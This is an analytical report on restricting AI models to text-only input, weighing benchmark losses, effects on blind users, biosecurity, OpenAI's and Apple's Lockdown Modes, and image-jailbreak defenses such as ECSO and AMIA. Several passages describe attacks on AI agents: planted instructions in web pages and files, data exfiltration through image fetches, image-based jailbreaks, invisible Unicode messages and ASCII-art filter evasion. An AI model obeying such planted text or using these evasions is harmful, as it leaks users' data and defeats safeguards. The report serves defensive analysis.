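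An overall exam score can hide these losses. Suppose 10 of the 100 questions in an exam depend on a figure, and a model answers 90% of the written questions and 80% of the questions with figures correctly, for a total of 89. Without the figures, it has to guess among four options and gets 25% of those ten right on average. The total falls only to 83.5, even though the model is now just guessing on every question with a figure. Buyers should therefore check the score on the questions closest to their own work, which are the ten with figures for a hospital that needs scans read and the other ninety for a law firm that works from contracts.

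### Agents that operate a computer

Many agents (models that take actions through tools) now operate computers by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. OSWorld 2.0 tests this with 108 long tasks on a working Linux computer. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, which saw the computer only through screenshots, earned 77.9% of the available credit and met every requirement in 41.7% of the tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for the model of the same name at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test's developers revised the tasks in August 2026, so the two companies' figures may not be comparable.

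A text-only agent has to read a description of the screen instead, usually the accessibility tree. This is an outline of a program's buttons, fields and labels, and it exists mainly so that screen readers can read it aloud to blind users. The tree includes some information that a screenshot doesn't. *Tactile* (2026) gives the example of a screenshot with the word "Send", which usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to an enabled button or what a click will change. But real programs often supply trees that are incomplete, out of date or misleading, so *Tactile* recommends reading the tree first and falling back on the screenshot when the tree fails, an option that a text-only restriction removes.

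Gaps in the accessibility tree also explain why test designers have moved towards screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents on several operating systems, can supply screenshots or the tree but uses only screenshots in its main experiments, because every platform can produce them, while some programs provide little or no tree.

Two small experiments compare the inputs, but neither tests a current leading model without the screenshot. *ProjGuard* (2026) started with screenshots and added the tree. GPT-5.2 completed 59.0% of tasks either way, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 61.5% to 68.0%, so the tree evidently contains information that at least one strong model missed in the screenshot. When the models instead received screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and fields, both scored 56.4%.

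*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested agents with the tree alone and then with the screenshot added. In a calendar application, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 harmless tasks with the tree alone and 9 of 105 with both. The difference of about 4 percentage points in favor of text could easily be chance, since a rough 95% interval runs from 4 points worse to 12 points better without the screenshot. That range is wide for a model that completed only about a tenth of the tasks. Planted instructions diverted the agent in 9 of 104 attempts with the tree alone and 11 of 105 with both, which is also no clear difference. The planted text was in the tree in both conditions, so removing the screenshot did not remove the attack.

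Text descriptions also add delay and expense. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that giving agents the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen's elements, along with the screenshot slowed them considerably in programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice office suite, because the computer took a long time to generate the tree. The tree could also add thousands of tokens to every step. Agents often needed fewer steps with it, but they needed more in the Chrome browser and the code editor Visual Studio Code. Tasks in the image editor GIMP sometimes went faster with the tree. Even there, it would only partly make up for losing images, since it can list GIMP's menus but can't show the photograph that the user wants to edit.

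Many office tasks don't require an agent to look at a screen. In Toolathlon Verified, a set of 108 tasks in business, data analysis and web research, agents work through more than 600 tools across 32 applications, for example to retrieve a record or change an entry. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 completed 77.8% of the tasks on the first attempt. This score can't be compared directly with OSWorld 2.0 scores because the tasks are too different. A company whose applications offer such tools would probably lose little without screenshots, but a text-only agent may not be able to work in old software that has no tools and a poor accessibility tree.

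### Whether a model needs images to be good at text

Turning off image input leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model keeps whatever it learned from pictures in training. The router company could therefore disable uploads without making its help desk worse at answering typed questions. The company needs to consider training only if it wants a model that has never processed images, perhaps because it doesn't trust a setting to stay off. It would then need to know whether such a model is worse at text.

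The most direct evidence comes from *More Than Seeing*, in which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch at six sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters active per token. Both models in a pair were trained on the same text in the same order, including the text that accompanied images. One received the image vectors, and the other received an identical blank vector in place of each one. The loss on pure text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, differed within pairs by 0.006% on average and by at most about 0.13%. Average scores on 15 text benchmarks were also close.

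Training on images helped models answer some text-only spatial questions. In the largest pair of models, the image-trained one still did better at finding positions, navigating and planning moves. Its advantage in geometry and everyday physics was less consistent. A company that needs written route directions or warehouse layouts may therefore have reason to prefer a multimodal model, even with image input disabled.

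Training on images also uses computing power that could have gone to text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three ratios of image data to text. With one multimodal token for every ten text tokens, a model needed about 4.7% more computing than a text-only model to predict text equally well. It needed 9.8% more with two multimodal tokens and 16.9% more with three. By this estimate, a developer who leaves out images gets the same general text ability with slightly less computing. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) likewise found that visual data did little harm to text performance, even in equal proportion to text.

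These models learned from images and text together from the beginning. Many developers instead attach an image encoder to a finished language model, as in Qwen 2.5-VL and Pixtral. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compared such models with their language-only counterparts on a task that is much easier when presented as a picture than as text. The visual training did not make the models meaningfully better at the written version. Although they could use pictures, they had not learned to visualize what they read. A different training method helped somewhat, so the usual method is probably what limits them.

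*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) reports a contrary result. Models trained on images of document pages did better across several benchmarks than models trained on the text extracted from those pages. Extraction discards figures, layout and the form of equations, so the models trained on images had more information to learn from. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, both models in each pair had all the text. The two findings are compatible if images help mainly where text extraction has lost information.

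For now, a model trained without images should be about as good at most written work as a multimodal model of the same size and training quality. However, the experiments with matched pairs used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the leading developers may put their best training into multimodal models. The company should compare the available models on its own typed questions.

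### How often people send images or speech

Published usage figures show that non-text input is common, but they don't directly measure the share of messages that include it, which is what an operator needs to know. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) classifies 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide as multimedia, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Multimedia was the fastest-growing use, helped by a new image generator in April 2026. The figure covers making pictures as well as analyzing and retrieving them, and users could still type requests for new pictures under a text-only restriction. But OpenAI sorts messages by purpose, so a photographed homework problem may count as tutoring instead. The share of messages with an image attached could therefore be lower or higher than 7.8%.

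According to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT’s most popular features* (2025), uploading an image came first in OpenAI's list of the ways people used ChatGPT, ahead of searching the web and generating an image, while dictation came sixth. The list gave no percentages, but the order suggests image input is more than a niche feature.

Google's *AI Mode U.S. Insights* reports that more than one in six searches in AI Mode, the company's conversational search service, use voice, images or video. Searches with images have grown by more than 40% a month since launch. The one-in-six figure overstates the share of searches that a restriction would spoil, because it includes spoken questions, many of which would lose little as text.

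Measuring use as a share of messages can also understate the loss. If a typical conversation has ten messages and users attach a photograph only to the first, half of all conversations include a photograph when only 5% of messages do. The later messages may make no sense without the picture. The router company should count conversations and look at a sample of the pictures to see how many customers could have typed the same information.

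Neither OpenAI's figures nor Google's describe business use well. OpenAI counted only accounts that individuals normally manage, and Google's figures come from a search service, which attracts different questions from a help desk. Among businesses, the share of cases that include photographs may range from most at a car insurer to almost none at a payroll service.

### People who can't easily type a substitute

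An average loss of 13 solved problems in 1,000 may fall mostly on a few people. A sighted customer can type that the second light on the router is red, but a blind customer may have hoped the model would say what color it is. Typing a description therefore fails the people who depend most on the picture. Blind people have the same problem with medicine labels, printed letters and the settings on a cooker, which is why apps such as Be My Eyes offer them descriptions of their photographs.

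Blind users may also want an agent to operate programs that are awkward to use with a screen reader. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) studied blind people using these agents on desktop applications. Success varied by application and seemed to depend on how the program was built, how visible its controls were, and the task. Some participants avoided using agents for banking, passwords and personal documents. Others stopped using them for a type of task after repeated failures, and trouble with advanced formatting in Microsoft Word discouraged some of them from trying similar editing in OneNote.

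The success rates in this study cover only the tasks that participants chose to attempt, so we can learn little from them about the help that blind people want but don't trust an agent to give. They also don't show what a text-only restriction would do. But where a program lacks a usable accessibility tree, both the screen reader and a text-only agent will work poorly, while an agent that sees the screen may still find the right button. The restriction would take away help in the programs that are hardest for blind people to use. Disability law may limit how much of this loss an operator can accept.

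Speech is easier to replace. A text-only restriction still lets a person with a tremor, little schooling or full hands speak to a phone, whose dictation software turns the words into text before the model receives them. The user loses whatever the transcript leaves out, such as a hesitant tone or the rattle of a failing fan. People whose accent or speech impairment the software handles badly lose much more, because it gets their words wrong. An average error rate for all speakers would hide this, so an operator should test transcription with the people most likely to rely on it.

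In archives, medicine and repair work, the loss from text-only input depends on how much of the information someone has already put into words. Text extraction usually captures a typed letter from 1950, but it may drop handwritten notes in the margin of a ledger or attach them to the wrong entry. A doctor can describe where a rash is and how long it has lasted, but describing its color and edges takes much of the judgment the doctor wanted help with. A patient's description will be worse. Misreading a photograph can also do harm, so the medical value of image input depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how many people want it.

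In field repair, an experienced technician can describe a fault in text by naming the part, giving the serial number and saying where the corrosion is. A trainee needs more help but may only know that something looks wrong, so the trainee loses more under a text-only restriction. Less experienced users seem likely to lose more wherever describing a picture takes some of the same knowledge as interpreting it.

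### Harmful uses that also disappear

Some dangerous requests also depend on a picture. Unlike in an image jailbreak, the picture is part of the question, so the model can't fully help without it, even if it doesn't refuse. This could be a reason to restrict images even for a model that no adversarial image can jailbreak.

Virology is the best-measured case. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Human experts scored 0.221 on average. Anthropic reports scores of 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for approved users), 0.59 for Mythos 5 and 0.55 for Opus 5. Anthropic treats any score at or above the experts' average as notable and counts the test as evidence about the risk of biological weapons. Small differences between the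 models mean little, because Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on an older version of the test.

The argument for restriction is that a model this far above the experts could help people interpret laboratory results they don't understand, but could not see those results without image input. This argument is stronger for beginners than for experts. Anthropic's main worry at the current level of capability is that a model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Such a person may not know which features of a photograph to describe, while a trained virologist could describe them in text and ask the same question.

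The size of the benefit is still uncertain, because the score of 0.58 with images doesn't show how the model would do with a written description of each picture. Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, passing Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. Anthropic lists these tasks separately from the test with images. Closing image input would remove one kind of help but would probably leave most of the model's planning ability in place.

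Legitimate scientists lose the same help. A graduate student may be no better than a would-be attacker at describing a failed experiment in words, so the restriction also hurts honest beginners the most. A ban on all images also affects people far outside virology, such as a botanist who wants to ask about a photo of a leaf, and it still allows anyone to type a dangerous question about a virus.

Anthropic restricts by subject. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that reads detailed images and PDFs but sends many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards. This approach lets the botanist keep using images and also covers typed questions, but it relies on software to recognize dangerous requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that its filters still block some harmless ones. Restricting input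 to text does not require judging each request. Adding a text-only restriction to subject filters makes most sense if the operator fears that the filters miss dangerous pictures more often than dangerous text.

A stalker could give a model a photograph and ask where someone took a holiday picture, or who a stranger in a crowd is. Describing a face in text would be a weak substitute for a photograph, because an ordinary description fits thousands of people. Descriptions of places would work somewhat better, since a user can type out a street sign or mention a church beside a tram stop. A text-only restriction should therefore prevent nearly all identification from faces and a good part of the location-finding, at least through the restricted model.

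The benefit to the person in the photograph is smaller if the stalker can use another service. A router company that closes its help desk to images protects almost nobody from stalking, because few stalkers would have used a help desk. The same decision by the provider of a popular general assistant could noticeably hinder stalkers who don't look for an alternative. It would also stop a journalist from using the assistant to check where a photograph of an attack was taken, and a blind person from asking it which relative is in a family picture. A provider can instead train the model to refuse to name strangers while still describing what they are wearing, though the model may still name them in some cases, which it couldn't do if it never received the image.

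## Choosing where to apply the restriction

The router company rents its model, so it can decide what its help desk passes to the model, but not how the supplier builds or releases it. The supplier's options range from training a model that never learns to read pictures to blocking image input for only a few customers. The table lists the options, roughly from broadest to narrowest.

| Option | What it stops | Who loses | How to undo it |
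|---|---|---|---|
| Train a text-only model | Images and sound in every product built on the model | All users of those products | Train an encoder and attach it, or train a new model |
| Release the model without its encoder | The same, until someone adds an encoder | All users of the released version | Restore the encoder or train another |
| Refuse non-text input at the programming interface | Images and sound in customers' requests | All customers of the service, or of one product | Change a setting |
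| Close image input for some users, subjects or regions | Images from those people or about those subjects | Those people, and anyone with a legitimate question on the subject | Change a permission, filter or license |
| Block images by source | Images that arrive by one route, such as web pages | People who need the model to see those images | Change a setting |
| Hold image input back until the model passes tests | All images for a limited time | People who would have used the feature sooner | Open it when the results are good enough |

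Typed jailbreaks and instructions planted in text remain possible under all six options.

### Models that can't read images

A model trained only on text cannot turn pixels into vectors, so nobody can attack it with an adversarial image, even if a setting is wrong. The experiments with matched pairs suggest that it may also be about as good at written work as a multimodal model. But its users lose image input in every product, including those where images posed little risk.

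How long the restriction lasts depends on who has the weights. Anyone who downloads an open text-only model can attach an image encoder to it with some extra training, as many developers do. This doesn't affect the router company, because its own copy still can't read pictures. It is a problem for a developer who wants to stop determined users from interpreting laboratory photographs or identifying strangers with the model. Keeping the weights private means that only the developer can add image input.

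Releasing a multimodal model without its encoder has the same immediate effect as releasing a text-only model, and it saves the cost of training a separate one. But image input is easier to restore, because the language model has already learned to use image vectors and the missing encoder may be publicly available. In an encoder-free model such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the developer would have only one small matrix to remove, and someone could probably train a replacement cheaply.

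Leaving out the encoder makes more sense for a company that runs its own copy of an open model. If an employee later switches on image upload by mistake, the system will most likely return an error, because nothing in it can turn the picture into vectors.

### Refusing images at the programming interface

Companies that rent a model usually send it requests through a programming interface, which sets the format of each request. The format typically labels each part as text, image or audio, so the provider can refuse everything except text without judging what a picture shows.

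When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it applied a text-only restriction at the programming interface. The model could read both text and images, having been trained on them together by 2022, but customers of the interface could send only text while OpenAI prepared image input with a single partner. OpenAI could therefore lift the restriction later without training a new model.

The router company can apply the same rule to its help desk alone. It has to refuse non-text files before any of its software decodes them, or the risk from decoder flaws remains. Most images reach an agent that operates a computer as screenshots from its own tools, and a check on customers' requests misses these.

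### Closing image input for some users, subjects or regions

A provider can restrict image input for certain users to prevent misuse or prompt injection, but the two goals require opposite choices. To prevent misuse, the provider would block image input for users it has reason to distrust, such as anonymous accounts, and allow it for verified customers. This does little against prompt injection, because the user who passes on the malicious image is usually honest. To prevent prompt injection, the provider would block image input for the users whom outsiders most want to attack, such as executives with access to confidential files, who may be its most trustworthy users.

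The router company might let its repair technicians upload photographs, but not the public. A picture of a scorched socket is useful to the technicians, and they have little reason to attack their employer's model. But if customers email photographs to the technicians, who then upload them, the model still receives images from the public.

Restrictions on what a picture shows, such as faces, are narrower still. In July 2023, while image input was still in testing, The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that OpenAI was masking faces before GPT-4 processed a picture. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, the company feared legal trouble in places that require consent to use biometric data. So at least part of the delay to GPT-4's image input came from concerns about facial recognition, not jailbreaks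 or adversarial images.

Blind users of Be My Eyes, the one partner with access, lost the most when faces were masked. Deccan Herald reported that one blind tester, Jonathan Mosen, had used the model to tell the shampoo from the conditioner and shower gel in a hotel bathroom. Masking faces did not affect that use, but a complete ban on images would have prevented it. Testers also wanted to know what the people around them looked like, as a sighted person can see at a glance, and Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) called the lack of facial descriptions frustrating and disappointing for them.

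By the time OpenAI widely released GPT-4V in September 2023, it was relying on trained refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person, and that OpenAI had reduced its accuracy at identifying people to 0% in internal tests. The model also refused questions about a person's race or age and most requests to guess their character. OpenAI was working on a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone.

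Masking faces before the model receives an image stops it from recognizing them, but also rules out harmless descriptions and fails if the software misses a face. A trained refusal allows finer distinctions, but an attacker may get around it with prompts. Both methods require a program to open and examine the image, so restricting by subject doesn't remove the risk from decoder flaws. The biology and cybersecurity filters that Anthropic uses don't remove that risk either.

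Meta has restricted image input by region. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models in the European Union. It said the regulatory environment there was too unpredictable and gave no security reason. The license for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld rights to the image-reading models from people living in the EU and companies based there, but let them use the text-only models. The exclusion did not cover end users, so a person in Lyon could still send a picture to an American product built on an image-reading model.

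Meta had made these models by adding image-reading parts to its Llama 3.1 text models and leaving the text weights unchanged. European developers could already download the text models, so in effect they lacked only the image-reading parts. They lost more with Llama 4 in 2025, when a similar license term shut them out of the whole model, because Meta had trained it on text and images together and released no text-only version.

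A regional limit would be a poor security measure. An attacker in another region still has image input, and once a developer has published the weights, a license can't stop anyone from copying the files across a border. The limit can reduce the provider's legal risk, which seems to have been Meta's purpose.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

A company can also accept or refuse images based on their source. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that prevents ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web or displaying images in its ordinary answers. Users can still upload images and generate new ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a setting for a small group of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations. It was first available on business, education and healthcare plans. In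 June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode refuses a picture from a website but accepts the same picture as an upload, because OpenAI built the mode to stop data from leaving. Suppose a lawyer asks ChatGPT to summarize a web page, and the page contains a planted instruction to collect private details from the conversation. The attacker still needs a way to receive them. Fetching or displaying a picture stored on an outside server requires sending that server a request, which can carry information. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* therefore lists image retrieval among the outbound routes that the mode closes. An uploaded picture is already on OpenAI's servers, so ChatGPT doesn't have to contact an outside server to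 read it.

The mode also limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages and stops it from downloading files for analysis. It turns off Deep Research, which searches the web at length, and Agent Mode, which carries out tasks online. OpenAI says it disables a feature entirely when it can't give strong deterministic guarantees that data will be safe. A deterministic guarantee holds whatever the model does. Training a model to refuse offers no such guarantee, because a planted instruction may still cause it to behave differently.

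According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't stop a planted instruction from reaching ChatGPT in a stored web page or an uploaded file, or from making the answer wrong. If the lawyer uploads a contract in which the other side has hidden an instruction, the summary may leave out a clause. The mode should make it much harder for the other side to obtain the lawyer's own documents, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee this, because data may leave through connected apps or by methods nobody has found yet.

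Apps are probably the largest gap in Lockdown Mode. In administrator-managed workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically switch off every app. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable untrusted apps, and not to let even trusted apps write or send anything if an attacker might see the result. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat.

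Copying OpenAI's rule about images would achieve almost nothing for the router company, because its customers upload their pictures and its help desk fetches none from the web. An operator whose model does browse might block web images for a different reason, which is that strangers control them. Blocking them would keep out adversarial images and lettering, but not the written text on the same pages.

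How a picture reaches the model is also an unreliable guide to who made it, because a customer can save a picture from a web page and upload it unchanged. The company could accept only photographs that customers take inside its own app, which would exclude most forwarded pictures. A customer could still photograph a hostile message on another screen, but the photograph would be less likely to preserve subtle pixel changes.

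### Apple's Lockdown Mode

Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022 for the very few people who might face highly sophisticated attacks, restricts what reaches their phones. According to Apple's *Lockdown Mode support*, Messages blocks most attachment types other than certain images, videos and audio, and disables links and link previews. The phone also blocks FaceTime calls from people the user hasn't called in the past 30 days and disables some complex web technologies, so pictures may be missing from websites. Ordinary calls and plain text messages still work.

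The main threat is mercenary spyware, which companies sell to governments to break into particular people's phones. Such spyware often exploits errors in the software that opens a file, and an image decoder on the router company's server may have the same kind of flaw. Apple still allows some common kinds of media rather than limiting messages to text, which probably spares users much of the inconvenience while leaving attackers fewer file formats to exploit.

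There is good evidence that Lockdown Mode has stopped real attacks. *Triple Threat* (2023), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, examines attacks with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. In October 2022, NSO's customers began using an attack that needed no action from the victim. It first targeted the iPhone's home-automation software and then made the phone process images received through iMessage. For a short period, targets who had turned on Lockdown Mode received warnings during the attack. The researchers saw no case in which the attack succeeded against a phone in that mode.

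Citizen Lab also cautioned that NSO may have learned to detect Lockdown Mode and avoid triggering its warnings, because the warnings stopped although NSO showed no sign of having given up the attack. Citizen Lab also saw no successful attacks on iOS 16.1 or later, with or without Lockdown Mode, so part of the protection may have come from ordinary Apple updates that fixed or weakened the flaw.

A case from September 2023 bears more directly on image input. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) describes an attack that used malicious images inside message attachments. The attack could take over a fully updated iPhone without any action by its owner, and the researchers found it on the phone of someone who worked for a civil society organization in Washington. Apple's security engineers confirmed that Lockdown Mode blocks this attack. Updates couldn't have protected the victim, because Apple didn't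 yet know about the flaws. Refusing the attachment would have worked without that knowledge, which is the best argument for closing an input altogether.

In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on any device in Lockdown Mode (MacRumors, *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked*, 2026). The headline is stronger than Apple's statement, which covers only attacks Apple knew about. Citizen Lab had noticed that the 2022 versions of Pegasus erased more of their traces from a phone's logs, so an attack could have succeeded without Apple finding out. Still, more than three years without a known success is impressive, because the people who turn the mode on are among those spyware customers most want to reach.

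There may now be an exception to this record, though it doesn't involve mercenary spyware. In November 2026 the California security firm Calif posted a video in which it appears to break into an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode with a malicious PDF. Calif sent the file by AirDrop, which passes files between nearby devices and isn't mentioned in Apple's list of Lockdown Mode restrictions. Cybernews' *Apple’s Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video* treats the break-in as genuine and notes that Calif has shared details of earlier ones with Apple. But *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) points out that by November 8 Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not responded, and it cites a warning that such videos are now easy to fake. According to BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*, the owner also had to accept the file, so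 the attack needed the victim's help.

If the video is genuine, the attackers predictably sent the file another way after Apple restricted messages. After the attack that combined home-automation software with iMessage, Citizen Lab similarly advised developers to treat everything an attacker can reach through a single identifier, such as an Apple account, as one attack surface. An operator who refuses images in the chat window should likewise check email attachments, shared folders and any other route to the same decoder.

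Apple's experience suggests that refusing files protects against flaws in the software that opens them. It provides no evidence about whether text-only input also protects against jailbreaks or prompt injection, which can succeed even when all the software works as intended.

### Waiting for test results

A provider can also withhold image input temporarily and use the delay for testing. OpenAI reports doing this with GPT-4. From March to early August 2023, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried the Be My Eyes feature. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. More than a thousand other early users tested image input over three months, and OpenAI studied a sample of their requests to learn how people would use it.

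The trials uncovered ordinary errors as well as security problems. One blind tester complained that the model had confidently described an item that wasn't on the menu. Testers reported that the model got better at describing things and reading printed words during the pilot.

OpenAI converted a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether images could bypass its existing safeguards. It also replaced words in harmful requests with pictures, such as a knife for "kill", and used such examples for further safety training. Afterwards, the model refused 97.2% of requests for help with illegal activity in OpenAI's internal tests. The model and a separate refusal system together met OpenAI's target of refusing 100% of harmful requests presented as screenshots.

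A model can pass the tests and still have weaknesses that they don't cover. OpenAI cited the work of Qi and colleagues on computed images, but the tests it describes all used lettering or recognizable pictures. Outside experts found that the model usually refused to write about a well-known hate group if the user typed its name, but might write a song praising some hate figures when given only a picture. OpenAI said it had added refusals for some, but not all, content of this kind. It also judged the model unfit for any medical use, but released it with that warning.

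Be My Eyes had about 500,000 blind and low-vision users, and because of the delay some 484,000 of them were still waiting for the feature in September. The testers averaged 25,000 / 16,000 ≈ 1.6 descriptions a day. If the others had used the feature as much, they would have received about 756,000 descriptions a day. The true number was probably much lower, because people who volunteer to test a feature tend to use it more than others. OpenAI may also have delayed for reasons unrelated to safety, since it warned in March that it expected to be severely short of computing capacity.

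A delay is most useful if the provider decides beforehand which results would end it. Otherwise commercial pressure may end it too early, or it may drag on because someone can always think of another attack. Image input is also harder to withdraw after release than to withhold beforehand, because people come to depend on it.

### What counts as text

Most messages are easy to classify as text or non-text, but a few common formats are harder, and the router company has to decide how to classify them before it writes its rule.

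PDFs cause the most trouble. Many contain a text layer, which stores the words as characters. A text-only restriction allows software to extract these characters and pass them to the model, but not to send the model an image of each page. Some services do both, so the company should ask its supplier what happens to an uploaded PDF. Scanned letters often have no text layer, so under a strict rule the model would receive an empty document.

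Extracting a PDF's text is safer in some respects than giving the model a picture of the page, but it can pass along words that the picture wouldn't show. These include white text on a white background and text outside the visible page. Both methods also require software to open the file, and PDF software can have security flaws. A company can avoid that risk by refusing PDFs and asking customers to paste the text into the chat.

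Some drawings are stored as code. In an SVG file, for example, a red circle is a line of text that gives its center, radius and color. A model that reads this code receives ordinary text tokens, so the restriction allows it, and an attacker can't make the tiny pixel changes that adversarial images require. The model receives an image only if a program renders the file and sends it the result. SVG files can also contain embedded photographs, as well as comments that never appear in the drawing, where an outsider could leave an instruction.

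Any photograph can be turned into a long string of letters and digits, and many programming interfaces accept images in this form. A rule that only requires a request to consist of characters would therefore let every photograph through. Whether the string is image or text input depends on where the service sends it. It is image input if the service decodes it and passes it to an image encoder, and text if it reaches the tokenizer unchanged, in which case the model can usually make little of it.

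A text-only restriction doesn't block pictures made of typed characters, such as a large letter A made of asterisks, because they are text. Attackers can use them to hide a forbidden word from a filter that looks for its normal spelling.

A text-only model can accept transcribed speech, but the security benefit depends on who transcribes it. If the customer's phone does, the company never receives an audio file. If the company transcribes an uploaded recording, the model still receives only text, but the company's software has to open an untrusted file.

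A person can't always check text-only input by reading it, and invisible characters are the clearest example. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that take up no space on the screen. A customer may unknowingly copy these characters along with a paragraph from a website. The tokenizer still turns them into tokens, and the model may be able to read a message in them. The company could delete them all, but Persian spelling relies on one of them and many emoji on another. It would do better to keep the few that its customers' languages need and remove the rest before the text reaches the model.

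## Converting or screening images and audio before the model reads them

A company can accept pictures and recordings but still give its main model only text, by having other software convert each upload to text first. It can also let the model see a picture after altering it or checking it with a filter. Users lose less with either approach than when a company refuses uploads. How much protection remains depends on which of the four routes of harm the company is most worried about.

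### Answering again from a caption

Researchers often compare new defenses with ECSO, a method that Gou, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* in 2024. It is based on two observations about the open models of the time. When a typed harmful request came with a harmless picture, four of the five models gave a harmless answer only about 20% of the time, but without the picture all five did so nearly every time. The models were also good at recognizing harmful answers afterwards, and two of them judged more than 95% of 1,000 answers correctly.

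ECSO uses this ability to catch unsafe answers that the model gives because of the picture. F denotes the model, v the picture and x the user's question.

1. The model answers as usual, producing F(v, x).
2. The model rereads the question with its own answer and judges whether the answer is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption c of the picture, with the question in view so that the caption covers the relevant details.
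4. The model answers x again from c, without v, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

Gou and colleagues tested this on requests whose harmful part was in the picture. With the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of harmless answers rose from 48% to 90% when the picture showed lettering, and from 49% to 86% when it showed a generated scene with lettering underneath. When the same requests were typed as plain text, 82% of the answers were harmless. They attribute ECSO's lead over plain text to the instruction in step 4, so part of the gain does not come from captions. Removing the picture evidently helped too, because when they kept the caption and the instruction but put the picture back, the share of harmless answers fell in all eight categories of harm, by between 1 and 27 percentage points.

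The main model in ECSO reads the pixels in the first three steps, so ECSO is not a text-only restriction. A company would meet the definition if it had a separate program convert every picture to text beforehand, but caption errors could then affect any user who sends a picture. ECSO replaces a picture only when step 2 raises an alarm, which happened for at most 4.6% of harmless questions in the original tests.

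Captions can easily leave out what the user needs. In one example from Gou and colleagues, the question was whether a gray elephant was standing in front of a brown one. The model answered incorrectly when it was given a general caption that described a circus trainer and one elephant. It answered correctly when the caption was written with the question in mind and gave the positions of both animals.

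*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) retested ECSO against a different attack and found much less benefit. The researchers typed harmful requests disguised as code or formal logic and attached an unrelated picture. On two open models, ECSO changed the attack success rate by −2, −7, −1 and +4 points, none of them statistically significant. It seemed to lower the rate by 8 to 38 points when the researchers filled its internal prompts with the plain request behind the disguise, which a deployed system never has. The original results for lettering may still hold, because the pictures in this test contained nothing harmful to convert. But captions are unlikely to help against disguised typed requests, which a text-only restriction also lets through.

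*AMIA* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) raises another objection, that ECSO overlooks harm that comes from the picture and the text together. Suppose someone sends a photograph taken from the edge of a roof and asks whether to step forward for a better view. If the caption mentions the sunset but not the edge, the question looks harmless.

AMIA keeps the image but blacks out the 3 of its 16 squares least related to the typed text. The model then states the intention of the whole request before answering. This adds about 14% to the computation. Against adversarial images, LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted 40.4% of attacks with no defense, 69.5% with ECSO and 89.5% with AMIA. With the intention step alone, it resisted 78.5%, still more than with ECSO.

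AMIA's lead over ECSO was much smaller, at 50.6% to 47.6%, when the harmful request was in the picture as a scene with lettering. On Qwen2-VL-7B, a simple written reminder to behave safely beat both methods on those requests. The scores support the objection only indirectly, since AMIA and ECSO differ in several ways.

### What survives in an invoice, a recording or a screen

Captions describe a picture in sentences but may omit any words in it. Character recognition finds the letters in a picture and returns them as text, usually without describing anything else. Converting business documents often requires both.

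Suppose the router company gets a scanned invoice for three routers at €80 each, €240 in total. Someone has stamped PAID at an angle across the total and written "only 2 arrived" in the margin. An employee asks the model how much the company still owes. The table shows which of these details each kind of conversion would plausibly keep.

| Part of the page | Character recognition | General caption | Caption written for the question |
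|---|---|---|---|
| Printed items and total | Nearly all of it, perhaps with columns mixed up | "An invoice for routers" | The total, probably the items |
| Stamp | Garbled or missing where it crosses print | "A red stamp" | The word PAID, if legible |
| Handwritten note | Often wrong or missing | "Some handwriting" | The words, if legible |
| Which item the note refers to | Lost | Lost | Kept if the captioner works it out |

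The model would answer that the company owes €240 if it saw only the printed text, nothing if it also saw the stamp, and €160 if it saw the note but not the stamp. It would need the whole page to answer correctly that the supplier owes the company €80. Each wrong answer would look correct to anyone who checked it against the converted text. The company could run both kinds of conversion and send pages with stamps or handwriting to a person.

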